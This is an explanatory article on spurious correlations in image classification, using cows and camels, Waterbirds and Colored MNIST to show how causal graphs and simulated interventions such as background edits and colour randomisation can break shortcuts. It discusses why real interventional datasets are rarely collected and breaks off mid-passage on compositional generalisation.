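# Simulating interventions on the environment in image data when real interventional data cannot be collected

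## Spurious correlation and causal graphs

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the name of the animal in it. Engineers feed it thousands of labelled photographs and adjust it until its answers match the labels, so it picks up whatever regularities the photographs contain, including accidental ones. People photograph cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly on sand, so a classifier trained on such pictures can do well by relying on the colour of the ground. An experimenter would take both animals to both places and photograph them there. Since that is seldom practical, researchers alter existing pictures or generate new ones to resemble the photographs the experiment would have produced. To judge whether they succeed, they need to know exactly what the experiment would have changed, which they can write down as a causal graph.

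### What ordinary training rewards

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a neural network trained to tell cows from camels fails on cows at the beach because it has learned to separate green landscapes from beige ones. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already reported a similar failure in a commercial tagging service. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a second seaside picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

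Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with images from motion-triggered cameras at fixed spots in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal images from the ten locations it had trained on and 41% from new locations in the same region. Cropping each image to a box around the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at the training locations. Background is therefore probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

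The usual training method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the network settings $\theta$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. Any visible property that lowers the average will do, whether it belongs to the animal or to the ground. The ground is often the easier of the two, because it fills half the frame while the hump may be small, blurred or behind a bush. Background colour is, in the words of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), "a very easy signal to use, and it barely hurts the loss". *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) builds the same imbalance into a synthetic version of the problem: the background matches the animal 95, 97 or 99%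 of the time, depending on the dataset, and its signal is a hundred times as large as the animal's. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, insist that a model which leans on such a signal is working as designed. Ignoring useful information would be wasteful, unless someone forces the model to ignore it.

Some invented numbers help with the vocabulary. Suppose 1,000 training photographs come in equal parts from Switzerland and from a desert country.

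| | Switzerland | Desert country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on pasture | 405 | 5 | 410 |
| Cow on sand | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Camel on pasture | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Camel on sand | 5 | 405 | 410 |

The label, $Y$, is what the classifier must predict: cow or camel. The environment variable, $E$, is a condition present when the picture was taken that does not define the label. Here it is pasture or sand; elsewhere it may be the light, the viewpoint or the make of a hospital scanner. All images that share one label and one environment form a group, so each of the table's four rows is one group. In 820 of the photographs, the animal is on its usual ground, with cows on pasture and camels on sand. This correlation between animal and ground is spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold where people later use the classifier. The other 180 photographs, which show cows on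 sand or camels on pasture, are called counterexample images because they break the correlation.

A classifier that labels photographs with green backgrounds "cow" and those with beige backgrounds "camel" gets 82% of these photographs right but every counterexample wrong. This failure shows up in its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group it handles worst, which is zero.

The usual test would not expose the green-means-cow rule. Practitioners shuffle their images before setting some aside for testing, so the test images contain the same correlation as the training images and the rule scores 82% again. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling discards useful information. If cows stand on pasture in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, the difference is a sign that the link between cows and pasture is unstable, and pooling the pictures hides that difference.

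*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for measuring how much a spurious correlation harms a classifier. It places photographed birds on separately photographed backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of its 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images, but only 60.0% on the worst combination of bird type and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so it had memorised the counterexamples without learning enough from them to recognise new ones reliably.

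Adding a penalty strong enough to stop the network from memorising the training images hardly changed average accuracy (95.7%), but accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. This is expected from ERM, which minimises average loss. The group's 56 images contribute about 1% of that average, so a network that cannot fit every image lowers its average loss by fitting the common cases instead of the rare ones.

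These are baseline figures from 2019. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds for a method that directly minimises the loss of the worst group, though the method needs to know the group of every training image. Worst-group accuracy can also hide failures within a group, because it averages over all the images in that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a small Waterbirds group for its test, and most existing methods lost accuracy on that group.

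### The graph behind the photographs

The animal and the ground are correlated, although changing the ground would not change the animal. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) suggests that they have a common cause, the country where the photo was taken. Switzerland, for example, has many cows and much pasture. A common cause of $E$ and $Y$ is called a confounder, $C$.

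The invented table follows this story exactly. In the Swiss column, 405 of the 450 pasture photographs show a cow, and so do 45 of the 50 sand photographs. That is 90% either way, so for someone who already knows that a picture is Swiss, the ground carries no information about the animal. The same goes for the desert country, at 10% either way. Pool the two countries, though, and 82% of the pasture photographs show a cow against 18% of the sand photographs. The whole correlation comes from the pooling. (In a real dataset the confounder is usually hidden: the files hold pixels and labels, and nobody noted the country.)

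Each node in a causal graph is a variable. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a study of bias in medical image datasets, defines an arrow from A to B as meaning that A causes B. The arrows never form a loop. Ilse and colleagues propose the following graph for problems of this sort.

```
       E  →  H_E
     ↗           ↘
  C                 X
     ↘           ↗
       Y  →  H_Y
```

$X$ is the finished image. Between the causes and the image stand two sets of visible properties: the environment features $H_E$, such as a green expanse or a beige one, and the label features $H_Y$, such as horns, a hump, the shape of the legs. Structural equations carry the same content in a form that one can calculate with. Each variable gets its value from its direct causes:

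$$
\begin{aligned}
&C \quad \text{(comes from outside the model)}\\
&E := f(C)\\
&Y := g(C)\\
&H_E := h(E)\\
&H_Y := k(Y)\\
&X := r(H_E, H_Y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The sign $:=$ marks a directed assignment. The country helps determine the ground, but changing the ground does not change the country. Each equation also has its own noise term, which papers tend to omit for brevity. Without noise, every Swiss photograph would show the same animal on the same ground.

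The only path from $E$ to $Y$ that does not run through the image is $E \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$. It is called a backdoor path because it leaves $E$ against the direction of an arrow, through one of $E$'s causes. The path makes ground and animal correlated, even though the ground does not influence the animal along it. Since $H_E$ depends on $E$, the green expanse also predicts "cow".

The graph is an assumption, which Ilse and colleagues offer as their belief about many such problems. Kaddour and colleagues warn that the data at hand often cannot test assumptions of this type, and that no data could test some of them. For example, someone who had only the right-hand column of the table, with no record of the countries, could not tell whether a common cause had produced the correlation or whether the ground somehow determined the animal. Knowledge about cows and about how people take photographs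 rules out the second explanation. Much of what follows depends on there being no arrow from $E$ to $Y$, so this assumption should be checked in every new application. It is safe for pasture and camels, but might not be for a hospital ward and a disease that patients can catch there.

A classifier has to work against the arrows. The animal gives rise to its visible shape, the shape and the scenery give rise to the pixels, and the classifier starts from the pixels and must get back to the animal. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, named this anticausal prediction. Their example is a handwritten digit: a person means to write a 7, the intention sets off a movement of the hand, and the movement leaves the image. Prediction in the direction of the arrows can imitate a mechanism that exists in the world. Backwards there is only inference, by Bayes'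 rule,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)},$$

and the best answer depends on how common each label is. The same blurred brown shape is more probably a camel in a collection that is full of camels.

Confounding makes this worse, because two trails now connect the pixels to the label. The trail $X \leftarrow H_Y \leftarrow Y$ holds wherever the animals keep their usual appearance. The trail $X \leftarrow H_E \leftarrow E \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$ holds only while countries, grounds and animals are correlated as they were in the training data. ERM does not favor the first trail and will normally use both.

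If $Y$ is the label an annotator assigns after looking at an image, then the image causes the label. According to Ilse and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues separate the true label, which causes the image, from the annotation that a person derives from it. The distinction matters most in medicine. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) classifies the ways a dataset can change by the direction of the arrow. A change in annotation policy is a risk when the image causes the label, and a change in the proportion of sick to healthy patients is a risk when the label causes the image. In the cow and camel example, the animal was there before the photo was taken, so the label causes the image and the graph above applies.

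### Setting the environment instead of observing it

An intervention on the environment, written $do(E)$, sets $E$ from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. In the equations, $E := f(C)$ becomes $E := e$, where $e$ is a value that the experimenter picks or draws at random for each photograph. The other equations stay the same. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into $E$, which here is only the arrow from $C$. This removes the backdoor path, so the ground no longer carries information about the animal. Ilse and colleagues stress that the intervention happens in the world before the photograph is taken, for example by moving a cow to a desert.

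Selecting photographs that already have the desired ground does not give the same result as changing the ground. Of the 500 pasture photographs in the table, 450 are Swiss and 410 show a cow. Selecting pasture therefore selects mostly Swiss photographs, and most of those show cows. If the experimenter instead put pasture under all 1,000 animals, half of the pictures would still come from each country and half would still show cows, because changing the ground doesn't change where a photograph was taken or which animal is in it.

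Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it. The machine's gauge is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing its needle to zero does not change the pressure.

The distinction separates three kinds of question about the same photographs. An observational question concerns the data as collected, such as how many of the pictures taken on sand show a cow. An interventional question concerns a whole population after someone has set a variable, such as what the pictures would look like if every animal, cow or camel, had stood on sand. A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already occurred, such as how a particular photograph of a cow would have looked if she had been standing on sand. Kaddour and colleagues note that the last two differ visibly in image editing. Images drawn from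 the interventional distribution, given the features of the object and the background, may vary widely, whereas counterfactual versions of one photograph should be identical except for the background.

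## What an intervention on the environment does to the training data

The causal graph also allows one to calculate the difference between setting the ground and observing it. Since every variable depends only on its direct causes, the joint probability splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(C,E,Y,H_E,H_Y,X)=P(C)\,P(E\mid C)\,P(Y\mid C)\,P(H_E\mid E)\,P(H_Y\mid Y)\,P(X\mid H_E,H_Y).$$

The intervention $do(E=e)$ strikes out the factor $P(E\mid C)$ and fixes $E$ at $e$ in the others, a rule that Kaddour and colleagues present as the truncated factorisation. Summing what remains over every variable except $Y$ gives

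$$P(Y\mid do(E=e))=\sum_{c}P(Y\mid C=c)\,P(C=c)=P(Y).$$

For someone who merely observes that the ground is $e$, the sum is

$$P(Y\mid E=e)=\sum_{c}P(Y\mid C=c)\,P(C=c\mid E=e).$$

Only the weights differ. In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, Switzerland has a weight of 0.9 among the pasture pictures, which gives the 82% share of cows counted earlier. If an experimenter lays pasture under every animal, Switzerland's weight stays at 0.5 and the share of cows stays at 50%.

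Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, prove the same equality for any number of confounders. They also measure confounding between two variables by how much predictions of one differ depending on whether the other is observed or set, summed over both directions. In a graph like this one, the measure equals twice the mutual information between the two variables. The measure is about 0.64 bits for the 1,000 photographs, and randomising the ground reduces it to zero.

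### Changing only the visible ground

Moving a cow to a desert changes $E$. Spreading sand over the pasture around her changes only $H_E$, the visible environment features, and she is still in Switzerland. Ilse and colleagues point out that this is enough, because $E$ reaches the image only through $H_E$. The intervention $do(H_E)$ strikes out $P(H_E\mid E)$. Country, ground and animal remain correlated as before, but none of that correlation gets into the picture. If the experimenter draws the visible ground from a distribution $Q$, the images for each label follow

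$$P(X\mid Y)=\sum_{h_E,\,h_Y}Q(h_E)\,P(h_Y\mid Y)\,P(X\mid h_E,h_Y),$$

which is also what moving the animals would produce, given the same mix of grounds. A classifier that trains on images and labels cannot tell the two procedures apart. A training method that also uses the recorded value of $E$ could, since the file would still list "pasture" for a picture that shows sand.

Because of this equivalence, image editing might be able to simulate moving a cow to a new environment by changing the colour of the pixels around it. The edit has to cover everything in $H_E$. Deserts have hard shadows and dust as well as beige ground, and a classifier can use any of these that the edit misses.

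The intervention also has to act on the right variable. Reddy and colleagues discuss CutMix, which assembles a new training image from patches of other images, and apply it to handwritten digits whose shape, ink colour and background colour are correlated. Mathematically, this is an intervention on $X$, the finished image. Each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colours, so the confounding remains in the new image.

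### Cows, camels and a shape cue

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that 95% of each stand on their usual ground. The classifier can also use the animal's outline, which matches the true animal in 80% of the pictures of each species. In the other 20%, distance, blur or a bush in the way makes a cow look camel-shaped or a camel look cow-shaped. Outline and ground are independent given the animal.

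With equally common animals, Bayes' rule in odds form is

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid \text{shape, ground})}{P(\text{camel}\mid \text{shape, ground})}=\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{cow})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{camel})}\times\frac{P(\text{ground}\mid\text{cow})}{P(\text{ground}\mid\text{camel})}.$$

For a cow-shaped animal on sand, the shape contributes a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the ground contributes 0.05/0.95. Their product is 0.21, which is below 1, so the best answer is "camel". Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 photographs, 25 show cows on sand, 20 of them cow-shaped. Another 475 show camels on sand, 95 of them cow-shaped. Answering "camel" for all 115 cow-shaped animals on sand is therefore right 95 times.

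If a coin toss decides the ground for every animal, 250 cows and 250 camels stand on sand. Of these, 200 cows and 50 camels are cow-shaped, so the odds that a cow-shaped animal on sand is a cow are 200 to 50, or 4 to 1, the same as from the outline alone.

| Picture | Odds of "cow" as photographed | Odds of "cow" after randomising the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cow-shaped, on pasture | 76 | 4 |
| Camel-shaped, on pasture | 4.75 | 0.25 |
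| Cow-shaped, on sand | 0.21 | 4 |
| Camel-shaped, on sand | 0.013 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, the odds are above 1 on pasture and below 1 on sand, whatever the outline. The most accurate classifier for these photographs therefore classifies every one by the ground alone, and collecting more photographs of the same kind would not change that. In the right-hand column, the outline determines every classification.

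| Share of animals on their usual ground where the classifier is used | Accuracy of the ground rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 80% |
| 50% (random) | 50% | 80% |
| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 80% |

The ground rule's accuracy equals the share of animals on their usual ground, so the shape rule is more accurate once that share drops below 80%. The same threshold applies to training. If an experimenter randomises the ground in a fraction $\alpha$ of the photographs, the share on usual ground becomes $0.95-0.45\alpha$, which falls below 0.80 once $\alpha$ exceeds one third. Randomising slightly more than a third of the photographs would therefore make shape the better guide in every row, although the classifier would still be too confident about cows on pasture.

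### The price, and whether to pay it

Where the old correlation holds, the intervention lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%. Experiments also show a drop in accuracy.

Ilse and colleagues measured the effect of simulated interventions on Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so no rule based on shape can get more than about 75% right. Colour matches the label for 80% of the digits in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. A network trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) got 87.4% right in training and 17.1% in the test. Randomly changing hue and position during training lowered training accuracy to 72.1% and raised test accuracy to 74.1%.

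Removing a correlation from the training data lowers accuracy less when the label features are more reliable. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) replaced the top of each digit image with red or blue noise, and made the colour strongly correlated with whether the number was above or below 5. A classifier trained on these images scored 93.7% when the correlation held and 71.7% on a test without it. A classifier trained on data in which colour and label were independent scored 87.1% on such data and 88.0% on the test without the correlation. Both scores are less than seven points below the first classifier's 93.7%, because the digits were legible and their labels correct. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 38.0% with the first classifier to 83.6% with the second.

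Despite this loss, the shape rule has the highest possible worst-case accuracy in the cow and camel example. It is 80% accurate under every correlation between animal and ground, and no rule based on outline and ground can beat 80% when the ground is random. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for predictors whose output would stay the same if someone changed only the environment. The best of these predictors also has the best worst-case performance, provided that the environment is linked to the label only through a common cause or selection, that it carries no other useful information, and that every environment occurs with more than one label. Without such conditions, the guarantee can fail, because the predictor may discard features that would have helped in every environment.

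A serious objection to all this is that habitat is evidence of which animal is present. A zoologist who sees a blurred brown shape on a Swiss pasture is right to say "cow". Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, make the point with a medical test. A patient who tests positive on an accurate test may still be more likely healthy than sick if the disease is rare among people with the same background. A doctor who ignored the prevalence would make worse diagnoses. Similarly, a classifier that ignores the habitat loses information about which animal to expect.

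That information helps only if the correlation holds where people use the classifier. It probably does for a fixed camera pointed at the same Swiss meadow for years, so the rule based on the ground is the better choice there. For an app that accepts photographs from anywhere, nobody knows whether it does. Calling a correlation spurious, in Arjovsky and colleagues' sense, therefore means predicting that it won't hold in use, and the training images can't show whether that prediction is right.

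Sun and colleagues offer a way to keep the evidence and update it. Their model predicts label and environment together. When it moves to a new place, they divide its output by the old frequency of each combination and multiply by the new one:

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y,E\mid X)\ \propto\ \frac{P_{\text{old}}(Y,E\mid X)}{P_{\text{old}}(Y,E)}\,P_{\text{new}}(Y,E).$$

The new frequencies are estimated from unlabelled images taken in the new place. In the example, the classifier would multiply the shape odds for an animal on sand by 1/19 where 95% of animals keep to their usual ground, by 1 where the ground is random, and by 19 where the correlation is reversed. Its accuracy would be 95%, 80% and 95%, respectively. Tests on Colored MNIST and chest X-rays produced the same U-shape, with adapted classifiers doing best when the correlation was strong in either direction. The ordinary classifier got steadily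 worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, and classifiers that ignored the environment stayed level.

So the objection holds for anyone who has a sample from the place of use, has environment labels for the training images, and can assume that cows on sand look the same in both places. Someone who must release one classifier for unknown places has no new frequencies to multiply by. Even the adapted method benefits from a neutral starting point. Sun and colleagues train it with a correction that imitates balanced data, because a network that has learned only the shortcut has no reliable shape cue to combine with the new frequencies.

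### Other ways for the correlation to arise

The equality $P(Y\mid do(E))=P(Y)$ follows from a graph in which a common cause links ground and animal. Other graphs could produce the same 95%, and under some of them an intervention has a different effect.

**The label influences the environment.** If a zookeeper spreads sand in the camel enclosure because camels live there, $Y$ causes $E$. Intervening on the ground removes the arrow from $Y$ to $E$, and the equality still holds because putting grass in the enclosure doesn't turn a camel into a cow. Colored MNIST is another example, because its makers chose each digit's colour after looking at its label. Its two training sets differ in how often colour matches the label, and it would be easy to intervene on the wrong variable by assigning digits to the sets at random. Colour would still depend on the label in both sets, so Ilse and colleagues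 intervene on the colour itself.

**The environment influences the label.** Suppose 30% of patients in ward A catch an infection and 10% in ward B, and each ward has half of the patients. Overall, 20% are infected. Moving everybody to ward A raises the figure to 30%, so $P(Y\mid do(E))$ no longer equals $P(Y)$. Assigning patients to wards by lottery would not remove the correlation, because the ward causes infections. Any mark that reveals the ward would still help a classifier trained on these patients' X-rays predict infection.

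Here $do(E)$ and $do(H_E)$ have different effects. Randomly swapping the wards' visible marks between finished X-rays makes the marks useless for predicting illness, because they don't cause it. But adding ward A's marks to the X-ray of a healthy patient from ward B does not show what would have happened to her in ward A, where she might have fallen ill. It is therefore a mistake to keep her old label and treat the edited X-ray as a record of her moving to ward A, however realistic it looks.

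Selecting which images to keep can correlate animal and background even if neither influences the other and they share no cause. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the association between cows and pasture to selection bias. Suppose cows and camels each stood on pasture and in desert equally often, but a picture editor kept every photograph of a cow on pasture or a camel in desert and only one in nineteen of the others. Those two pairings would then make up 95% of the collection. In a similar example from Veitch and colleagues, a dataset admits only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, so genre and rating become correlated in the dataset.

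When the correlation between animal and ground comes from selection, it matters whether the intervention happens before or after the selection. If an experimenter moves cows to the desert and sends the photographs to the same editor, the editor rejects most of them and the correlation returns. Changing the ground in photographs the editor has already accepted breaks the correlation. Simulation therefore has an advantage over the real experiment in this case, as long as the editor chose by animal and ground alone. If the editor accepted cows on sand only when they were large and sharp, the selection also distorted how the animals appear in the data, and changing the background doesn't correct that.

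The environment can change the animal as well as the background. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of bears, whose fur colour depends on where they live, so fur is neither purely a label feature nor purely an environment feature. Replacing the snow behind a white bear with forest might not produce the same picture as the real intervention, because a population of bears that lived in the forest would have darker fur. To study such mixtures, the researchers gave digit images one noise colour if either the label or the environment variable was 1, and another colour if both were 0. Label and environment were independent in the training data, but the classifier still learned to rely on colour because it partly depended on the label. Accuracy was 90.3% on data of that kind and 67.2% once colour no longer depended on the label. Accuracy for the worst group was 0%.

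A second environment variable can also cause errors. Another version of the experiment balanced the noise colour against the label but added a green cross whose position was correlated with the label. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7% when that correlation disappeared. Similarly, if cows and camels tend to be photographed at different times of day, randomising the ground doesn't remove the correlation between the light and the animal.

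### What the images cannot settle

We cannot tell from the labelled photographs alone whether the correlation between ground and animal came from a direct effect of ground on animal, a common cause, a zookeeper, or a picture editor.

Records of where the images came from sometimes help. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) compares data from several sources, such as countries or hospitals. For instance, if the animal's frequency varies between sources overall but not among images with the same ground, this points to selection. Such tests work only under special conditions, including that all relevant attributes are recorded and have the same kind of link to the label. They fail when the sources also differ in the label features themselves, as when one hospital sees more women than another. Someone who knows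 how the images came about then has to supply the answer. The paper argues that this is easier than drawing a full causal graph, which seems right, since it is usually possible to find out, for example, whether a picture editor was involved.

The choice of graph affects results because different graphs require different training penalties. On a version of Colored MNIST, a penalty chosen to fit the graph reached 70.4% accuracy on unseen data, compared with 50.0% for the method of Arjovsky and colleagues and 30.9% for ERM.

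Observed data also cannot confirm that a trained classifier would ignore a change of ground. In a graph like the cow and camel one, if a classifier ignores the ground, its answers must be independent of the ground among animals of the same kind. Observed data can be used to test this independence, but a classifier can pass the test without ignoring the ground. For example, a classifier might recognise only brown cows on pasture and only black-and-white cows on sand. If the two colours are equally common on each ground, it recognises half of the cows on each and passes the test, yet moving any cow to the other ground would change its answer. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) states more generally that passing a conditional independence test implies nothing about how close a predictor comes to the stronger requirement of counterfactual invariance.

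In practice, the independence test may be a better guide than the theory suggests. Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial clue in product reviews by altering common words such as "the", then trained a model with a penalty for failing the test. Swapping the clue changed only 1.4% of the model's predictions. They could check this because they had made the clue and knew exactly how to swap it, which is rarely true of the background of a photograph.

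### One fixed ground or many random ones

An experimenter can put every animal on sand or assign each animal a ground at random. Either way, the ground carries no information about the animal, but training on the two kinds of data still produces different classifiers.

If the training data consists of 500 cows and 500 camels, all on sand, the shape rule scores 80%. A rule that goes by shape on sand but always answers "cow" on pasture gets the same score, because no picture shows pasture. Training accuracy therefore does not distinguish the two rules. If the ground is random instead, the second rule scores 80% on sand and 50% on pasture, or 65% overall, and ERM no longer selects it. Random grounds work better because they provide overlap, which means that every combination of animal and ground occurs in the data.

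*Noise or Signal* (2020) tested a noise intervention of this type by training a model on objects in front of randomly chosen backgrounds. The model had 17.3% higher accuracy on random backgrounds than one trained on the original images, and 22.3% higher when every background came from a class other than the object's. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8% across five test sets that all contained the correct object, and was barely above chance on backgrounds alone.

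When the images already exist, randomising a property has a further advantage over fixing it, because the property's original value doesn't need to be known. Turning every tilted digit upright requires working out how far each one is tilted. But adding an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle makes the final tilt uniformly distributed, whatever the starting angle was. Ilse and colleagues use this difference to explain a finding by Tellez and colleagues on tissue images from nine laboratories, whose stains differ in colour. Randomly perturbing the colours worked better than normalising them to a common standard. Normalisation imitates a fixed-value intervention, but it requires estimating each image's original colours, and errors in that estimate remain in the image.

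The noise must vary widely enough to hide the original value. Ilse and colleagues trained a network on randomly rotated digits to recognise which of three angles each digit had started from. It was right 92.6% of the time when the rotations were limited to 15 degrees either way, and 51.7% of the time when they covered the full circle, which is still better than the one in three expected from guessing. Narrow noise amounts to what Kaddour and colleagues call a soft intervention, after which the variable can still depend on its old causes. For example, colour still depends on landscape after a slight shift in hue, because most pastures remain greener than most deserts.

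Fixed values are still useful for measurement, where every object should appear under the same conditions. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) isolates the object's contribution by cutting the object out and placing it on uniform black, uniform white, or random noise that varies most at coarse scales. Using all three guards against problems specific to one background, such as a black cow being almost invisible on black.

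## Why real interventional datasets are rarely collected

In the cow and camel example, a coin toss decided the ground for every animal. Doing this with real animals would mean shipping about half of the cows to a desert and half of the camels to a pasture. Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, write that photographing the same class in all environments of interest may be "highly impractical", which is part of their case for simulating interventions with image generators. This is true of cows, but much less true of teapots, which are easy to move. The phrase also covers several different obstacles, and money would remove only some of them.

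### What stands in the way

Some combinations of object and setting are physically hard to arrange. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in assigned rooms and positions. They started with a list of 420 kinds of object and removed 55, including 16 that are hard to move, such as beds, eight that pose a safety risk, such as fire alarms, and two that are alive, such as plants. They removed another 52, such as golf clubs, because they were too rare. Outdoor conditions are even harder to arrange because a photographer who needs snow has to wait for it or travel to it, and either way the light and vegetation change too.

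In medicine, the obstacle is often harm to the patient. Repeating a CT scan on another manufacturer's machine just to collect data would expose the patient to more X-rays without helping her. Magnetic resonance imaging does not use X-rays, but a second session still takes time on an expensive machine that another patient may need.

Experimenters can also set only the variables they have thought of. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) points out that backgrounds and viewpoints are difficult and expensive even to measure in natural images. It also mentions that ladles often appear with a hand holding them, a correlation that few people would think to list in advance.

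A real experiment partly avoids this problem. The experimenter doesn't need to know the confounder, because a coin toss is unrelated to every cause of the label. Moving the cow also changes her whole surroundings, including details that an edit might miss.

Some interventional data can't be collected because the environment doesn't exist yet. No hospital, whatever its budget, can scan patients on a machine that will come out in three years. Mao and colleagues note that collecting a representative dataset is sometimes impossible because the world can change after training. Training on many of today's scanners might teach a classifier to ignore the effects scanners have on an image, but this assumes the next scanner will resemble the current ones.

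For most image datasets, intervention is impossible because somebody else has already taken the pictures. According to Barbu and colleagues, the large datasets come mainly from sites such as Flickr, where people post photographs they want to share. Few people want to share pictures of objects in unusual positions or places, such as a plate lying upside down in a bathroom.

### Two million photographs or ten thousand

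Even an experimenter who can set every variable might be put off by the multiplication. Suppose she wants 100 classes of object in front of 10 backgrounds, under 5 kinds of lighting, in 5 kinds of weather and from 8 viewpoints. That makes

$$100\times 10\times 5\times 5\times 8 = 200{,}000$$

combinations, or two million photographs at ten each. Every further variable multiplies the total again.

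An experimenter can break the correlation between the class and the conditions by drawing the background, lighting, weather and viewpoint at random for each photograph. This makes the conditions independent of the class with any number of photographs, so she doesn't need to cover every combination. For 100 classes with 100 photographs each, she needs 10,000 photographs in all.

| | Full crossing, ten of each | Random assignment |
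|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Photographs per class | 20,000 | 100 |
| Photographs per pairing of class and background | 2,000 | about 10 |
| Share of each class's 2,000 conditions that occur | 100% | at most 5% |

If the backgrounds are drawn independently, the number of photographs of a given class on a given background averages about 10 but varies by roughly three either way, so small correlations between class and background arise by chance. The experimenter can remove these by using each background exactly ten times per class and assigning the backgrounds in random order.

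A subtler problem is that each exact combination of background, lighting, weather and viewpoint occurs only about five times in the 10,000 photographs. A network that recognised the combination could narrow the possible classes from 100 to about five in the training data, but this would not help on new photographs. This is ordinary memorisation, which more photographs or a penalty against memorising would reduce.

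Full crossing therefore overstates the work the experiment requires, here by a factor of 200. Most of the difficulty is in being able to set the variables at all. A researcher who can put an object in front of any background on request can also take the 10,000 photographs, but reducing that number doesn't make the backgrounds any easier to control.

### How many combinations a network has to see

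Under random assignment, at least 95% of the conditions for each class have no photographs. Whether that matters depends on how well a network generalizes to combinations of class and condition absent from its training data.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify both an object and the camera angle. One of their sources, iLab-2M, contains two million images of toys placed on a turntable and photographed from 30 directions. This is a real intervention on viewpoint, and it was feasible because the toys were small enough to fit on a turntable.

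The researchers paired six kinds of vehicle with six horizontal angles, giving 36 pairings. They withheld six pairings for testing, with each vehicle and each angle appearing in exactly one of them, and trained networks on increasing numbers of the others. The total number of training images stayed fixed, so more pairings meant fewer images of each. As the number of training pairings grew, accuracy on the withheld pairings rose substantially, while accuracy on the pairings seen in training fell somewhat. The result was the same for rendered pictures of cars and for digits placed in different positions. When the number of photographs is fixed, it therefore seems better to photograph more pairings than to take more photographs of each.

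Part of this gain probably comes from weakening the correlation between vehicle and angle. If the training images show each vehicle from three of the six angles, the angle alone rules out half of the vehicles, but with five angles per vehicle it rules out only one.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the share of combinations more systematically. They trained networks from scratch to recognise two properties at once, such as the colour and the shape of an object, and tested them on pairings absent from training. The results fell into three ranges:

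- With less than 10% of the pairings in training, the networks learned spurious features, and their accuracy on unseen pairings was no better than guessing.
- With 25 to 75%, accuracy on unseen pairings was 60 to 80%.
- With more than 75%, it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

Adding more images of the same pairings did not help much. With four times as many training images, but each value of one property still occurring with only one value of the other, accuracy was still 60 to 80% lower on unseen pairings than on familiar ones. This agrees with the calculation for cows and camels.

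The share of pairings seen in training doesn't fully determine how well a network generalises, however. In one experiment with three digits and three colours, the network trained on six of the nine pairings, or 67%. It recognised the digits almost perfectly on familiar pairings, but accuracy fell by about 78% on the other three, to below the one in three expected from guessing. This is probably because each colour had occurred with only two of the digits in training, so the network could treat colour as evidence against the third, which was the digit shown in that colour during the test.

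In theory, far fewer pairings could be enough. Inside a network, each image becomes a long list of numbers, or vector. Uselis and colleagues consider the ideal case in which the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each property:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{red square}}=\mathbf{u}_{\text{red}}+\mathbf{u}_{\text{square}}.$$

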